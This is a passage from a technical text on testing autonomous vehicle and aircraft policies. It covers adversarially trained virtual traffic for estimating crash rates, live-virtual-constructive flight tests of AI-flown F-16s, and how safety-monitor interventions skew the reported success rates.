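Most moments on a road are useless for this training because nothing the virtual vehicles do could cause a crash within the next second. The "dense" method of Feng and colleagues learns only from the critical moments, which removed 99.78% of the time steps on the two-lane highway. The reward is based on the uncertainty of the final estimate, so the virtual vehicles learn to cause crashes in roughly their natural proportions.

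A rising crash count does not reliably show that this training works. In one version, where the traffic learned only from its own current behaviour, it caused many more crashes as training went on, but the resulting test underestimated the real crash rate. Traffic that stops trying a manoeuvre cannot learn that the manoeuvre is dangerous. The researchers avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that tried the adversarial manoeuvre 1% of the time.

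#### The speed-up and what it assumes

In simulation, the method needed roughly 900 to 2,400 times fewer runs than natural traffic to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. On the test tracks, it needed 156 runs on the highway, compared with an estimated 25 million in natural traffic, and 117 in the urban area, compared with an estimated 21 million, which is more than 100,000 times fewer in both cases.

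For the track tests, the researchers replaced the detailed model of natural driving with simplified models of car-following and lane changes. They expected the detailed model to require around 10,000 loops, which was too many for an academic group. The crash rates from the tracks therefore describe the Lincoln in this simplified traffic and are not estimates for Michigan roads.

Even with the detailed model, the result depends on several assumptions:

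- The natural probabilities have to be right. They come from driving recorded in programmes at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. If drivers elsewhere make the manoeuvre in the example three times as often, the crash rate it causes is also three times as high.
- Drivers have to treat the automated car as they treated the vehicles in the recordings, even after they get used to it.
- The test traffic has to be able to produce every crash that natural traffic could. If q is zero for some dangerous behaviour, no amount of weighting will recover the missing crashes.
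- The estimate covers other vehicles and road layout. It leaves out weather, among other conditions.

The Lincoln also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, with an average delay of 33 ms. The software could draw virtual vehicles into the camera image, but the driving decisions used the radio messages, so the crash rate does not include failures to detect another vehicle.

A MARL team could use the same formula for a fleet. If the virtual cars run copies of a policy that draws its actions at random, p comes from the policy and the team doesn't need traffic data. If the policy always takes the same action in the same situation, the team can oversample difficult starting positions instead. The team has fewer options as physical cars replace virtual ones, because it can steer only the virtual cars into adversarial manoeuvres. With four physical cars, it can reweight only starting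 positions and deliberately added disturbances.

### Live-virtual-constructive flight tests

Military test ranges have a similar problem with aircraft, which are too expensive and dangerous to crash. They use live-virtual-constructive (LVC) testing, which combines real platforms ("live"), people in simulators ("virtual") and computer-generated participants ("constructive"). The constructive participants correspond to the virtual agents in the car tests.

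The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built a system for this called Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments (TACE). APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime* describes TACE's role in a US Air Force programme for testing new autonomy software. TACE provides the LVC environment in which a real vehicle interacts with simulated participants, a safety "watchdog" that intervenes if the vehicle breaks preset limits, and a ground station where an operator can monitor the test.

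The longest public series of flights uses the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it with a crew on board. The flights began with simulated adversaries and later brought in real aircraft, much as the virtual cars were replaced in stages.

| Test | Aircraft flown by AI | Other participant | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | One | Simulated adversaries | AI agents controlled a real fighter in flight |
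| X-62A, 2023 | One | Crewed F-16 | An agent flew a dogfight against a human pilot |
| X-62A "Have Remy", autumn 2025 | One | Simulated missile | Agents mostly behaved as expected after simulation |
| Modified F-16, July 2026 | One | None described | An agent controlled the aircraft |
| X-62A, reported August 2026 | One | Live T-38 jet | The aircraft guided itself into intercept positions |

Have Remy, which Lockheed Martin revealed in February 2026, has the most detailed public account of its test design. According to the magazine Aerospace America, engineers developed dozens of agents in simplified, randomised simulations and moved the best ones through more detailed simulators. The crew watched the agents fly in the last simulator, then took at least five of them into the air over about six flights. On board, a crew member chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and handed control to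 the agent. The missile was simulated in the LVC environment.

The participants said the agents had made the transition from simulation to flight, which was the purpose of the project. The account gives no success rates, and escape was impossible in some scenarios, so a raw rate would mean little without a list of the scenarios. Agents sometimes flew in ways the pilots did not recognise. A test plan should therefore define a safe manoeuvre by measured limits, such as altitude and load on the aircraft, because familiarity is not a reliable sign of safety.

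A simulated missile cannot test whether the aircraft's own sensors would detect a real object. The later flights used a real target, a T-38. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62 guided itself using real infrared sensor data about the target.

None of these accounts describes two learned policies flying separate aircraft in the same test. In the dogfights, the two participants reacted to each other, but a person flew one of the aircraft. In Have Remy, one agent responded to a missile. These flights are useful evidence about moving a policy from simulation to a real jet, but they do not show how several such policies would interact in the air.

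The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force have converted several ordinary F-16s so that a pilot can switch between human and AI control. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the converted aircraft started check flights in June 2026 and flew under an agent's control about a month later, with pilots monitoring from the cockpit. DARPA (2026) says it will use them to test multiple AI agents and extend the flights to several aircraft. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, the programme manager likewise describes a "planned evolution" from single aircraft. With several converted jets, testers could begin with one real aircraft and constructive teammates, then replace the teammates with real jets one by one.

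### Safety monitors and what they hide

Tests with several physical agents usually need a safety monitor, which is a person or program that takes control when a machine breaks a limit. However, the monitor changes what the test measures. For example, if it can brake a car, the number of collisions depends on both the policy and the monitor.

Suppose four physical cars make 200 runs. In 180 of them, every car succeeds without help. Four runs end in a collision, and the monitor intervenes in the other 16.

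| Treatment of the 16 interventions | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 98% |
| Leave them out | 97.8% |
| Count them as failures | 90% |

Without the monitor, the failure rate would have been between 2% and 10%, depending on how many of the 16 runs in which it intervened would have failed. Readers can't work out this range from "four collisions in 200 runs" alone. Leaving those 16 runs out skews the result, as does counting them as successes, because the monitor intervenes in exactly the situations the policy handles worst.

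Interventions can also change which of two policies looks safer. Suppose a second policy has six collisions and two interventions in 200 runs. Its collision rate is 3%, compared with 2% for the first policy. But even if both interventions prevented a crash, the second policy would have failed in only 4% of runs without them, while the first could have failed in as many as 10%.

Mixed reality can help narrow that range. While the co-players are still virtual, the monitor can log its alarms about them without taking control, because those collisions do no damage. It should still intervene to protect people, walls and the car itself. If 30 of 50 logged alarms lead to a collision, about 60% of the alarms were necessary. That rate suggests that about ten of the 16 interventions in the all-physical runs prevented collisions, and that the unaided failure rate is about 7%. The estimate assumes that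 alarms are equally reliable with physical co-players, which the team can partly check by comparing the speeds and gaps at which alarms occurred in the two settings.

In a multi-agent test, an intervention also affects the cars that did not need one. If the monitor stops car A in the middle of the junction, B and C face an obstacle that the policy did not create. They may crash because of it, or avoid a crash that A was about to cause. The simplest solution is to end the scored run at the first intervention and record what follows separately.

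Strict limits can keep a policy out of the conditions that most need testing. If a monitor separates drones whenever they come within a metre, the test won't show how the policy performs in strong downwash at 20 cm. Loosening the limit in small steps, with spare drones and a net, gives better evidence, although any close passes still forbidden go untested.

Whether an intervention counts as a failure depends partly on what the team will deploy. If the deployed cars will carry the same monitor, the team should score the policy and monitor together, but still report how often the monitor intervenes, because a fleet that stops in 8% of runs may block every junction it uses. The monitor must also work with the data it will have after deployment, because one that relies on motion-capture cameras in the laboratory could react much later when it has to use a car's own sensors.

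In Have Remy, the crew took control when the agent had evaded the missile, when the missile had hit it, or when the aircraft exceeded its safety limits. The reason for each takeover matters because the first two are outcomes of the scenario, while the third cuts it short. Aerospace America does not report how many runs ended in each way, so its account does not show how often the crew had to take over for safety.

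For each policy and stage, the team should publish the number of interventions, the limit that triggered each one, the positions and speeds at that moment, and whether a person or a program took over. It should also publish the limits and any changes to them. If the minimum gap allowed between cars changed from 30 cm to 20 cm halfway through the trials, interventions may drop even if the policy hasn't improved.
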